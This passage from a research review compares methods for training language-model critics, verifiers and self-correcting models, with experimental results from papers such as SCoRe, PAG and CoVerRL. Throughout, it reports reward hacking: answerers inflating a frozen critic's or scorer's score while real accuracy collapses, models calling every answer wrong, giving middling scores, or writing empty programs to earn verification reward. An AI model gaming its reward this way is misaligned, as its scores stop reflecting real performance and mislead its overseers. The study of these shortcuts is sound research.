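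There is better evidence that the updated critic stayed useful. On WebShop, retrying with a critique raised the score by 6.5 points early in training and 7.5 late, while retrying without one raised it by less than 1 point in both phases. The critiques also became more specific, even though the critic's prompt told it to give general advice and leave out details of the attempt. The share that pinpointed a precise error or decision rose from 13 per cent early in training to 42 per cent late in training.

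### Critiques that a particular answerer can use

There is no way to compute an official score for a short story or a research report, so for such tasks Kim and colleagues train the critic with a reward from a judge model, gpt-oss-120B. They start from the idea that a critique's value depends on which model has to act on it.

Kim and colleagues first tested this on 1,000 writing prompts without training any models. Replacing a critic with a larger one raised the judged quality of the critiques by 0.10 to 0.33 points on a ten-point scale. But the same answerer followed the larger critic's advice no better on average, and its revisions improved by at most 0.15 points more. When they kept the critique and used a larger answerer, the score for following the advice rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points, and the revisions improved by an extra 0.3 to 0.6 points.

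An answerer can fail to carry out a critique that scores well for quality, as happened with a martial-arts story. Qwen3-8B's critique suggested a rival and a stronger mentor, and the answerer made most of the changes. Qwen3-32B's critique got a higher quality score but called for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. The answerer followed only a few isolated suggestions from it.

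The reward, TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), therefore covers the whole exchange. The judge reads the instruction, the draft, the critique and the revision, and rates four things from 1 to 10:

- whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness;
- whether the answerer acted on it;
- whether the aspect that the critique targeted improved;
- whether the critique and the revision stayed faithful to the instruction.

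The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. No formula combines the four ratings, so the rule that a critique must meet every condition depends on how strictly the judge applies it.

Suppose a critique recommends a clearer motive for the villain, and the revision leaves the motive unchanged but has a better ending. The critique would earn credit under a reward for better revisions or a reward for sensible-sounding critiques. It should not earn credit under TAIScore, because the improvement had nothing to do with the advice.

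Training then alternates for three rounds between GRPO for the critic and DPO for the answerer. In each round, the critic trains on 2,000 prompts, with four critiques per draft, and the answerer trains on 2,000 pairs, each containing a draft and a better revision. A judge that can't see the critiques decides which revisions are better than their drafts. The static versions train on the same total, 6,000 prompts and 6,000 pairs, in a single pass.

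The answerer and all the trained critics are Qwen3-8B. The table shows how well the answerer writes after training, on a general writing test and on research reports.

| Critic used to train the answerer | WritingBench | Reports: key points covered | Reports: quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained answerer) | 72.33 | 71.93% | 81.89 |
| gpt-oss-120B, never trained | 75.41 | 73.46% | 82.51 |
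| Trained for better revisions | 75.63 | 74.37% | 82.38 |
| Trained for critique quality alone | 75.18 | 74.19% | 82.32 |
| Trained with TAIScore, then fixed | 75.96 | 75.21% | 82.63 |
| TAIScore, updated in turns | 76.72 | 76.14% | 83.15 |

Training only the answerer, with the untrained gpt-oss-120B as its critic, improves the WritingBench score by 3.1 points. Training a critic first and then freezing it increases the gain to 3.6 points, and alternating between training the critic and the answerer increases it to 4.4. On 50 prompts, a majority of three annotators preferred the alternating version 36 times and the frozen-critic version 5 times.

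Training only the critic also helps if the answerer uses its critiques to revise. The untrained answerer's drafts scored 72.33, and its revisions scored 75.11. Revisions made without a critique scored 73.30, and those made with critiques of other drafts scored 72.88, so most of the improvement depended on having a critique specific to the draft.

The 0.8-point gain from alternation can't be attributed to the updated critic alone, because the answerer's training data also changed. In later rounds of the alternating version, the answerer learned from its own newer drafts, while in the static version every training pair came from the untrained model. Newer pairs could have helped even with a fixed critic. Three rounds of answerer training with one fixed critic would settle this, but Kim and colleagues report no such run. Their error margins cover variation from repeatedly sampling a trained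 model, but not variation between training runs.

They also tested fit more directly, by training three critics from the same starting point, each for a different answerer, and using each to train Qwen3-8B. The critic made for Qwen3-8B raised its score by 3.63 points, the one made for Qwen3-4B by 2.75 and the one made for Llama-3.2-3B by 2.29. Fit clearly matters, since both mismatched critics did worse than the untrained gpt-oss-120B. But the critic made for Llama-3.2-3B, an entirely different model, still provided 63 per cent of the matched critic's gain, and an answerer's own earlier version is presumably a closer match than that.

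### A rising score and a collapsing success rate

A frozen critic does far more damage when the answerer is trained directly to raise the critic's score. Han, Hu and Liu (2026) studied this in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, using a small continuous flow model with 105 million parameters. This kind of model starts with random numbers at every position of the answer, refines them all together over dozens of steps, and turns them into words only at the end, instead of writing one word after another.

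The critic here is a network that takes the unfinished numbers as input and predicts the probability that the final answer will be correct, without writing any text. Because its prediction changes smoothly with those numbers, the training procedure can calculate how to change each one to raise the prediction, and can adjust the model accordingly.

Han and colleagues kept a well-trained critic fixed while training a model on Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers into an expression equal to 24. The model improved at first. Between updates 250 and 1,500, however, its true success rate fell from 78 per cent to 0, while the critic's average log-odds of success on the training batch rose from about 3, or 95 per cent, to more than 80, or near certainty.

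With a frozen critic, accuracy on new puzzles started at 44.0 per cent, peaked at 49.3 and ended at 0.5. Unlike ECHO's frozen critic, this one was good to begin with, choosing a correct answer from eight attempts at the same puzzle 94 per cent of the time. Training it for longer before freezing it did not prevent the collapse. When the critic's final layers were refitted after every update of the model, accuracy peaked at 58.2 per cent and ended at 57.5. The refitting relied on a program that checked fresh answers, so this remedy needs a reliable source of correct labels.

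This is only partial evidence about critics that write feedback. The model could calculate exactly which changes would raise the critic's score, whereas GRPO has to find them by trial and error. ECHO's critic also doesn't decide the agent's reward. If its advice goes stale, the agent may waste its retries, but the official evaluator will still mark failures as failures.

The collapse can also happen with an ordinary text model. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by GRPO with a scorer that compares each solution with a reference answer. With the scorer fixed, the reward jumped to nearly 1 after about 120 steps, and average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 54.9 per cent before training to 38.9 per cent at the end. With the scorer updated at every step, accuracy rose to 58.0 per cent. A simple answer-matching rule, with no learned scorer, reached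 57.5 per cent, so updating mainly removed a problem that the learned scorer had introduced.

The scorer's accuracy on a standard test stayed close to 89.7 per cent throughout the updates. Such a test is evidently a poor measure of whether an answerer can fool a scorer, because it contains none of the odd solutions that the answerer learns to write. This scorer does not write critiques either, but its failure is closer to what could happen to a written verdict used as a reward.

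### When a fixed critic holds up, and how often to update one

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a case where a fixed score worked. They took a value network from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, froze it, and used its prediction as the only reward. After 300 steps, accuracy averaged 41.1 per cent over four tests, compared with 41.8 for PPO with true labels and an updated network. The frozen network's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones showed no significant decline.

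Correcting the score for its bias against long answers probably helped, as did then reducing it to pass or fail, so that an answer that already passed gained no extra reward from a higher score. Without the pass mark, accuracy on one test rose above that of ordinary PPO and then fell, as the model exploited the remaining bias by changing the length of its answers.

The test was also fairly easy for the frozen network. Both answerers started at 40.0 per cent and improved by less than 2 points, so their mistakes may not have changed much. The frozen network came from 100 steps later in the original run than the starting answerer, so it had already trained on the work of a slightly more advanced version of it.

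For written judgements, the best evidence on timing comes from *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Its model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, answers questions about sound recordings. A copy of the model listens to the same recording and compares the answerer's lines of reasoning in pairs. The reward for each line of reasoning is its outcome reward plus the share of comparisons it wins. At set intervals, the current answerer replaces the copy, unless the answerer's accuracy has fallen.

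| Steps between replacements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 74.6% |
| 100 | 75.6% |
| 200 | 76.1% |
| 500 | 76.0% |
| 1,000 | 75.1% |
| No critic, outcome reward only | 74.6% |

Replacing the critic every 50 steps removed the whole benefit. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the standard shifting too often for the answerer to learn from it. With replacements every 1,000 steps, the answerer scored 75.1 per cent, losing two-thirds of the benefit. It scored the same with a different model as a fixed judge. The best interval is uncertain because scores differed by at most 1.5 points on about 1,000 questions, with one training run per setting.

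A critic's ability may matter more than whether it is updated. *Prompt Codebooks* (2026) describes a method that uses a critic to learn better instructions for Llama-3.1-8B. Freezing the critic lowered average accuracy by 4.4 points over three runs, while replacing it with a three-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 9.5 points.

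## One model trained to check and correct its own answers

AudioRSI kept its critic up to date by copying the answerer's weights into it at set intervals. A model that uses one set of weights for both roles needs no copying, because every update changes the answerer and the critic together. But such a model can often earn its reward without learning to do both jobs. It can learn to answer well the first time and then repeat itself, or to call every answer right, or every answer wrong.

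### SCoRe: learning to use a second attempt

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered the first of these shortcuts in September 2024, while developing SCoRe. Their model answers each problem twice, with only a standard instruction between attempts. Without special training, Gemini 1.5 Flash was less accurate on the MATH benchmark on its second attempt than on its first.

They first tried imitation. In one version, they collected pairs of the model's own attempts, kept those in which the second attempt corrected the first, and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy was then 55.4 per cent on the first attempt and 41.2 per cent on the second. This drop isn't surprising, since every training example began with a wrong answer and the model never practised leaving a right one alone. After they added pairs in which both attempts were right, the second attempt was 0.4 points more accurate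 than the first.

Another version paired wrong answers with separately sampled right answers to the same problems. The model's second attempt scored 1.8 points higher than its first, but adding pairs of right answers removed even that gain. The model then scored 55.0 per cent on both attempts and no longer changed any wrong answers to right ones or right answers to wrong ones.

The imitation data also became outdated. During fine-tuning, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by its original version but worse at correcting its own new ones. A single model that learns from stored mistakes can therefore have the same problem as a stale critic.

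Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts removes that mismatch but not the shortcut. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon rarely changed its answer. On the training problems, a model can get the full reward either by learning to correct its answers or by getting them right the first time and repeating them. Only learning to correct would help on a new problem that the model first gets wrong, but the reward doesn't favour it.

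SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. Stage I rewards the second attempt while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The model can't improve its first answer, so it has to make better use of the second. Stage II rewards both attempts. With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁).

If α is 2, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for two wrong answers and −2 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Since r₁ is fixed once the model has given its first answer, the bonus simply triples the difference in reward between a right and a wrong second answer.

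The bonus might also teach the model to start with a mistake on purpose. If the first attempt gets credit for the whole exchange, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn 2. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0 per cent with or without the bonus, so there is no sign that this happened.

### A better first answer or a better correction?

The table gives percentage accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

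| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on one attempt | 61.8 | 59.4 |
| SCoRe without Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 |

Second-attempt accuracy rose by 23.0 points, but the untrained model's second answers were less accurate than its first, so anyone using it would have stopped at the first. Compared with the untrained model's first answers, the gain is 11.8 points, of which 7.4 come from a better first answer and 4.4 from correction. Ordinary training on one attempt already gives 9.2 points. Learning to correct therefore adds 2.6 points over ordinary training, or 13 problems out of 500, and requires a second output on every problem.

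The model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. The share of all problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 per cent. The model went from spoiling 30 per cent of its initially right answers to spoiling about 2 per cent, and from correcting about 10 per cent of its initially wrong answers to correcting 14.5 per cent.

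Correction mattered more for programming. Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe scored 52.4 per cent on its first attempt at HumanEval, slightly below the 53.7 per cent it scored before this training, but 64.6 per cent on its second. The model trained by imitation repaired faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, nearly as well as the SCoRe model did (59.8 per cent compared with 60.6), but when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1 to 54.3 per cent.

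Majority voting also improved accuracy more when some of the outputs were second attempts. With 32 outputs per MATH problem, voting over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the outputs to revise the other half raised it by 10.5 points.

### Models that state a verdict

SCoRe's model rewrites every answer without first outputting a judgement of whether it is wrong. In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to alternate between solving and verifying within one output, stopping when they judge a solution correct. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training began with 3,111 examples in which some of the model's own failed attempts, each followed by a verification, came before a correct one. Harder problems had more failed attempts. The loss excluded those attempts, so the model was not trained to repeat the mistakes it was learning to recognise.

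This fine-tuning alone raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51.0 to 81.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning then further improved its ability to verify and correct its answers. Fine-tuning the same model on an equal number of reasoning examples from the larger QwQ-32B-Preview gave 80.2 per cent. These two results don't show how much verification contributed to accuracy. Ye and colleagues later also reached 81.6 per cent with the same model using ordinary GRPO, though they trained it on different problems.

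*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) has a better set of controls. Its model answers, writes a review that ends in a verdict, and revises only if the verdict is "wrong". During training, it makes at most two attempts. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is right, and each verdict gets 1 if it is accurate. Revisions also get a bonus like SCoRe's.

Revising only after a negative verdict keeps the model from repeating its first answer. If that answer is in fact wrong, repeating it gets no reward, so only a different answer can be rewarded. When Jiang and colleagues had the model revise every answer regardless of its verdict, it soon stopped changing its answers, as happened in Kumar and colleagues' two-attempt training.

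PAG also has to stop the model from rejecting everything. A negative verdict opens up another attempt, which can earn a reward of its own. Suppose that revision keeps 95 per cent of right answers right and repairs 15 per cent of wrong ones, and that the verdict gets credit for the revision as well as for its own accuracy. Leaving out the bonus, and with p as the probability that the answer is right, the expected rewards are

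accept: p

reject: 0.95p + 1.15(1 − p).

Rejecting an answer gives a higher expected reward unless p is above about 0.96. If the verdict is rewarded only for its accuracy, the threshold drops to 0.5. PAG therefore passes no reward back from a later turn to an earlier one. In a run without this rule, the model came to call every answer wrong.

The table compares PAG with three controls that Jiang and colleagues trained. Each cell gives first-attempt accuracy and then final accuracy, in per cent. The last row gives the average over MATH-500, Minerva and two years of AIME.

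| Model and test | One attempt | Two attempts, no verdict | SCoRe, rerun | PAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 61.6 → 62.4 | 62.1 → 64.0 | 61.9 → 63.9 | 62.2 → 65.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH-500 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four tests | 34.7 → 35.5 | 35.8 → 36.9 | 34.8 → 37.4 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

PAG's final accuracy is 3.6 to 4.3 points above the first answer of a model trained on one attempt. With the smaller Qwen model, 3.0 of the 3.6 points come from correction. With Llama, most of the gain comes from a better first answer.

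Simple two-attempt training gets more than half of PAG's gain in each row, so stating a verdict adds only 1.2 to 1.4 points. The rerun of SCoRe beats simple two-attempt training in just one row, but it is not a strict replication, because no official code was available and Jiang and colleagues had to write their own version. Kumar and colleagues' shortcut did appear here, as the model changed its answers less and less often, but it reduced accuracy only slightly.

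The model's verdicts improved far more than its answers. On the smaller Qwen model's MATH-500 answers, verdict accuracy rose from 30.3 to 81.7 per cent. The starting figure is oddly low, perhaps because many reviews lacked a readable verdict. A model that approved everything would have been right about 53 per cent of the time. After training, the model approved 91.2 per cent of its right answers and rejected 65.8 per cent of its wrong ones, so its verdicts did depend on whether the answers were right.

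### Does practice at one role help the other?

When one model both solves problems and checks answers, a control experiment can't train one role without affecting the other, as it could with separate models. Rewarding the model only for its verdicts on answers also changes how it solves problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this side effect experimentally in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*.

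They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct with GRPO for 1,000 steps. One run rewarded the model only for correct solutions. Another had it write solutions, labelled each right or wrong by its final answer, and rewarded the model only for judging them correctly. Each verification batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and excluded problems the model always got wrong. Other runs combined the two tasks. The solving columns below give average accuracy on six mathematics tests, and the verdict columns give accuracy in judging solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

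| Training | Solving, 1.5B | Solving, 3B | Solving, 7B | Verdicts, 1.5B | Verdicts, 3B | Verdicts, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 45.6 | 59.8 | 64.5 |
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 | 46.0 | 55.2 | 68.8 |
| Verifying only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 | 62.3 | 65.7 | 69.5 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 | – | – | – |
| Verifying, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 | – | – | – |
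| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 | – | – | – |

Models trained only on verification solved problems about as well as models trained on solving, and they wrote much less. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 after training on solving. Training on solving hardly improved the smallest model's verdicts and made the middle-sized model's verdicts worse. Chen and colleagues call this an asymmetry, but it nearly disappears at 7B, where training on solving improved verdicts by 4.4 points and training on verification improved them by 5.0.

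Learning to verify might improve solving partly because many models check an answer by working the problem again. Ma and colleagues noticed this when they collected verifications for S²R, and had to prompt specifically for checks that did not re-solve the problem. If a model verifies mostly by solving, rewarding correct verdicts partly rewards correct solutions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model also learns to notice errors as it works. They tested models on 1,545 problems, each with the beginning of a solution into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. The model trained to verify recovered more often than either the original model or the one trained to solve.

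The comparison with solver training may make verification training look better than it is, because the solving-only control looks weak. The 7B control scored 70.9 per cent on MATH-500, while Jiang and colleagues measured 76.0 per cent for the same model before any training and 79.5 per cent after reinforcement learning on one attempt with the same training set. The two papers' test settings differ, and the control beat their figures for the untrained model on both AIME tests. The control's long outputs may also have reached the 10,240-token limit on the hardest problems. Matching this control does not establish that verification practice can replace good solver training.

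Alternating between the two tasks gave the best result at two of the three model sizes. It beat the better single-task run by 1.0 point at 1.5B and 1.4 at 7B, and was 0.1 behind at 3B. The schedule evidently matters, since the 7B model trained on both tasks in every step did worse than the solving-only control. Alternation also needs extra computation for the verification phases.

*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that solver training alone doesn't teach verification. The paper compares its method with earlier results for Qwen2.5 base models trained only to solve. At 1.5B, 3B and 7B, those models got 24.0, 32.5 and 41.7 per cent of answers right on average, and judged their own answers correctly 26.8, 35.8 and 46.6 per cent of the time. Each model's two figures are so close that it was probably approving almost everything it wrote.

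FABSVer has the model write its solution and verdict in a single output. A right answer earns 1 with an accurate verdict and 0.5 with an inaccurate one, while a wrong answer earns 0.25 with an accurate verdict and 0 with an inaccurate one. Under this reward, the model should approve any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. This low threshold is consistent with the model's behavior early in training, when it approved nearly all of its answers and its verdict reward rose only because the answers were improving. It began to identify its errors later, when its answers were improving more slowly.

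Average verdict accuracy ended between 73.7 and 79.8 per cent, but a model that is usually wrong can score highly by rejecting all its answers. The 1.5B model solved 4.6 per cent of AIME problems and judged 91.7 per cent of its AIME answers correctly, less than the 95.4 per cent it would have scored by rejecting every one. Its verdict accuracy of 81.0 per cent on MATH-500 shows that it can tell right answers from wrong ones, since it solved 56.8 per cent of those problems and would have scored only that by accepting every answer.

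Solving improved much less. FABSVer also updates the reference model during training, whereas the solving-only runs kept it frozen. Without those updates, FABSVer's average solving accuracy was 0.8 to 1.6 points higher than that of the solving-only runs. Transfer was larger in MarsRL, which used a stronger model. Training on verifying and correcting raised the accuracy of the solver's first answers on AIME 2025 about as much as training on solving did.

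### Fresh answers and stored ones

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V₁*, tested whether verification practice has to use the model's latest answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming problems to write solutions and to compare them in pairs, scoring each from 1 to 10. One version compared solutions it had just written, while the other compared solutions the model had written before this training began, eight per problem.

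At test time, each version wrote several programs and chose one through a tournament of its own comparisons. Both versions made the same number of comparisons. The version trained on fresh solutions did better on all three benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues drew the same lesson from stored corrections. But the final score depends on both writing good programs and choosing between them, so the test doesn't show which ability the stored solutions harmed.

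Training the model to compare programs also made it better at writing them. Even without selecting among several attempts, the jointly trained model wrote correct programs more often than a model trained only to write them. The difference was 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and 8.7 on CodeContests, although the joint model had made only half as many attempts at solving problems in training. On CodeContests, practice at comparing solutions produced a gain about 6 points larger than practice at scoring them one at a time.

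Singh and colleagues had to block two shortcuts. At first, the model gave every solution a middling score. Suppose scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the reward is 1 minus the score's distance from the truth. A model that can't yet tell right solutions from wrong ones then averages a reward of 0.5 whatever scores it gives, and a middling score guarantees that reward every time. They therefore gave no reward for a score more than 0.2 from the truth, so middling scores earned nothing.

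The second shortcut involved both roles. If training allowed comparisons between two wrong solutions, the model could earn the full verification reward by writing empty programs and recognising them as wrong. Singh and colleagues prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct solution.

### Learning without known answers

All of these methods need known answers during training. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) instead treats the model's most common answer as correct. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works at first and then stops working.

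Suppose the right answer is 12, and of 32 attempts, ten give 15, six give 12 and the other sixteen give scattered wrong answers. The vote picks 15, so the ten attempts that gave 15 are wrongly rewarded and the six that gave 12 wrongly get nothing. The sixteen scattered answers also get nothing, which is correct, so half of the 32 rewards are correct. Training makes the model more consistent, and once 28 attempts give 15, two give 12 and two give something else, only two of the 32 rewards are correct. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95 to 80 per cent during training.

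CoVerRL adds a check after the vote. The same model reviews up to eight of the solutions that reached the majority answer, and CoVerRL drops the problem from training unless most of the verdicts are favourable. To train the model as a verifier, CoVerRL labels solutions with the majority answer as right and a solution with the rarest answer as wrong. Whenever the model rejects a solution, it practises writing a revision.

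The ablations used Qwen3-1.7B-Base. These are its average accuracies on three mathematics tests and GPQA, in per cent.

| Training | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 27.1 |
| Majority vote only | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| CoVerRL, verifier frozen | 33.4 | 33.5 |
| CoVerRL, no filtering by the verifier | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| CoVerRL, no practice at revision | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| CoVerRL | 36.9 | 38.7 |

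With a frozen verifier, the method is hardly better than the majority vote. Training the verifier adds 3.5 points to first-attempt accuracy and 5.2 to final accuracy. Using the verifier's verdicts to filter out training problems explains only part of the gain. When the verifier was trained but its verdicts removed no problems, the model still did better than with the majority vote alone, so practice at verifying and revising seems to help directly.

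The frozen verifier was both untrained and out of date, as in the ablations of RL Tango and ECHO. Before training, the model correctly judged only 55.8 per cent of its own MATH-500 answers. The ablation therefore shows that the verifier needs training, but not that its training has to continue as the answerer changes.

In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) ran a second test of a frozen verifier. Their method uses the verifier only when the vote is close to evenly split, and trains it mainly on problems where the vote is nearly unanimous. With Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 18.2 per cent with the verifier updated, 9.8 with it frozen and 3.3 with majority voting alone. The share of problems with at least one right answer in sixteen attempts was 47.0, 28.8 and 17.6 per cent respectively, so here even a frozen verifier was useful. The frozen verifier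 also became less accurate during training, which does point to staleness, though AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

A frozen verifier can work well if it is first trained to give feedback. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a verifier that learns to write the feedback it would give if it could see a reference solution. The verifier was then frozen, and the generator trained with its feedback. The generator's first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent on a set of hard problems and from 10.7 to 14.7 per cent on the hardest set, while further ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

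### Rejecting everything, and revising without practice

Pan, Yan and colleagues also combined PAG with majority-vote labels, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The verifier began to reject nearly every solution, right or wrong. The model then revised correct answers, and final accuracy fell from around 45 per cent to almost zero. First-attempt accuracy later collapsed too.

The failed run followed PAG's rule against passing rewards back, so passing them back can't have caused the collapse. Pan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difference between the two kinds of example. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble one another, while wrong ones vary widely, and the verifier overfitted to the wrong ones. In RL Tango, the verifier drifted the same way because most early solutions were wrong. CoVerRL uses equal numbers of both kinds and did not collapse, but it also uses GRPO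 where the failed run used PPO, so the equal numbers may not fully explain the difference.

A working verifier can still lower accuracy if the model hasn't been trained to revise its answers. Without that training, the CoVerRL model's accuracy on GPQA fell from 31.0 per cent on the first attempt to 25.4 after revision, about the score expected from random guessing on four-choice questions. With it, accuracy rose from 32.9 to 33.6. No such drop occurred on the mathematics tests, where revising without the training changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.3 points. All of the training problems were mathematical, so the verifier probably raised more false alarms on GPQA's science questions and the model was less able to recover from them.

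### What shared weights gain and risk

A shared model needs only one set of weights in memory, and its verifier never lags behind its answerer. Training in one role can also improve performance in the other. It is hard to say whether these benefits outweigh the risks, because the main comparisons in these papers do not include two separate copies of the model, each trained for one role on the same exchanges. Zeng and colleagues did compare shared and separate models in their answer-and-evaluate loop. After they rebalanced the updates, the shared model matched the separate ones.

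The clearest risk is that a failure in one role spreads to the other. In the failed PAG run, the verifier rejected everything, which eventually ruined the model's first attempts as well. Separate weights would have made the answerer's first attempts safer, because the verifier's training could not have overwritten the answerer's ability to solve problems.

Sharing a model may also make the verifier more likely to miss the answerer's errors, a concern that DeepSeekMath-V2 raises too. CoVerRL measured something close to this. At the start of training, its verifier rejected about 22 per cent of the wrong majority answers. By the end it rejected nearly half, while discarding only about 5 per cent of the right ones. More than half of the wrong majority answers therefore still passed. A separate verifier of the same size might have missed some of them too, but Pan and colleagues did not try one.
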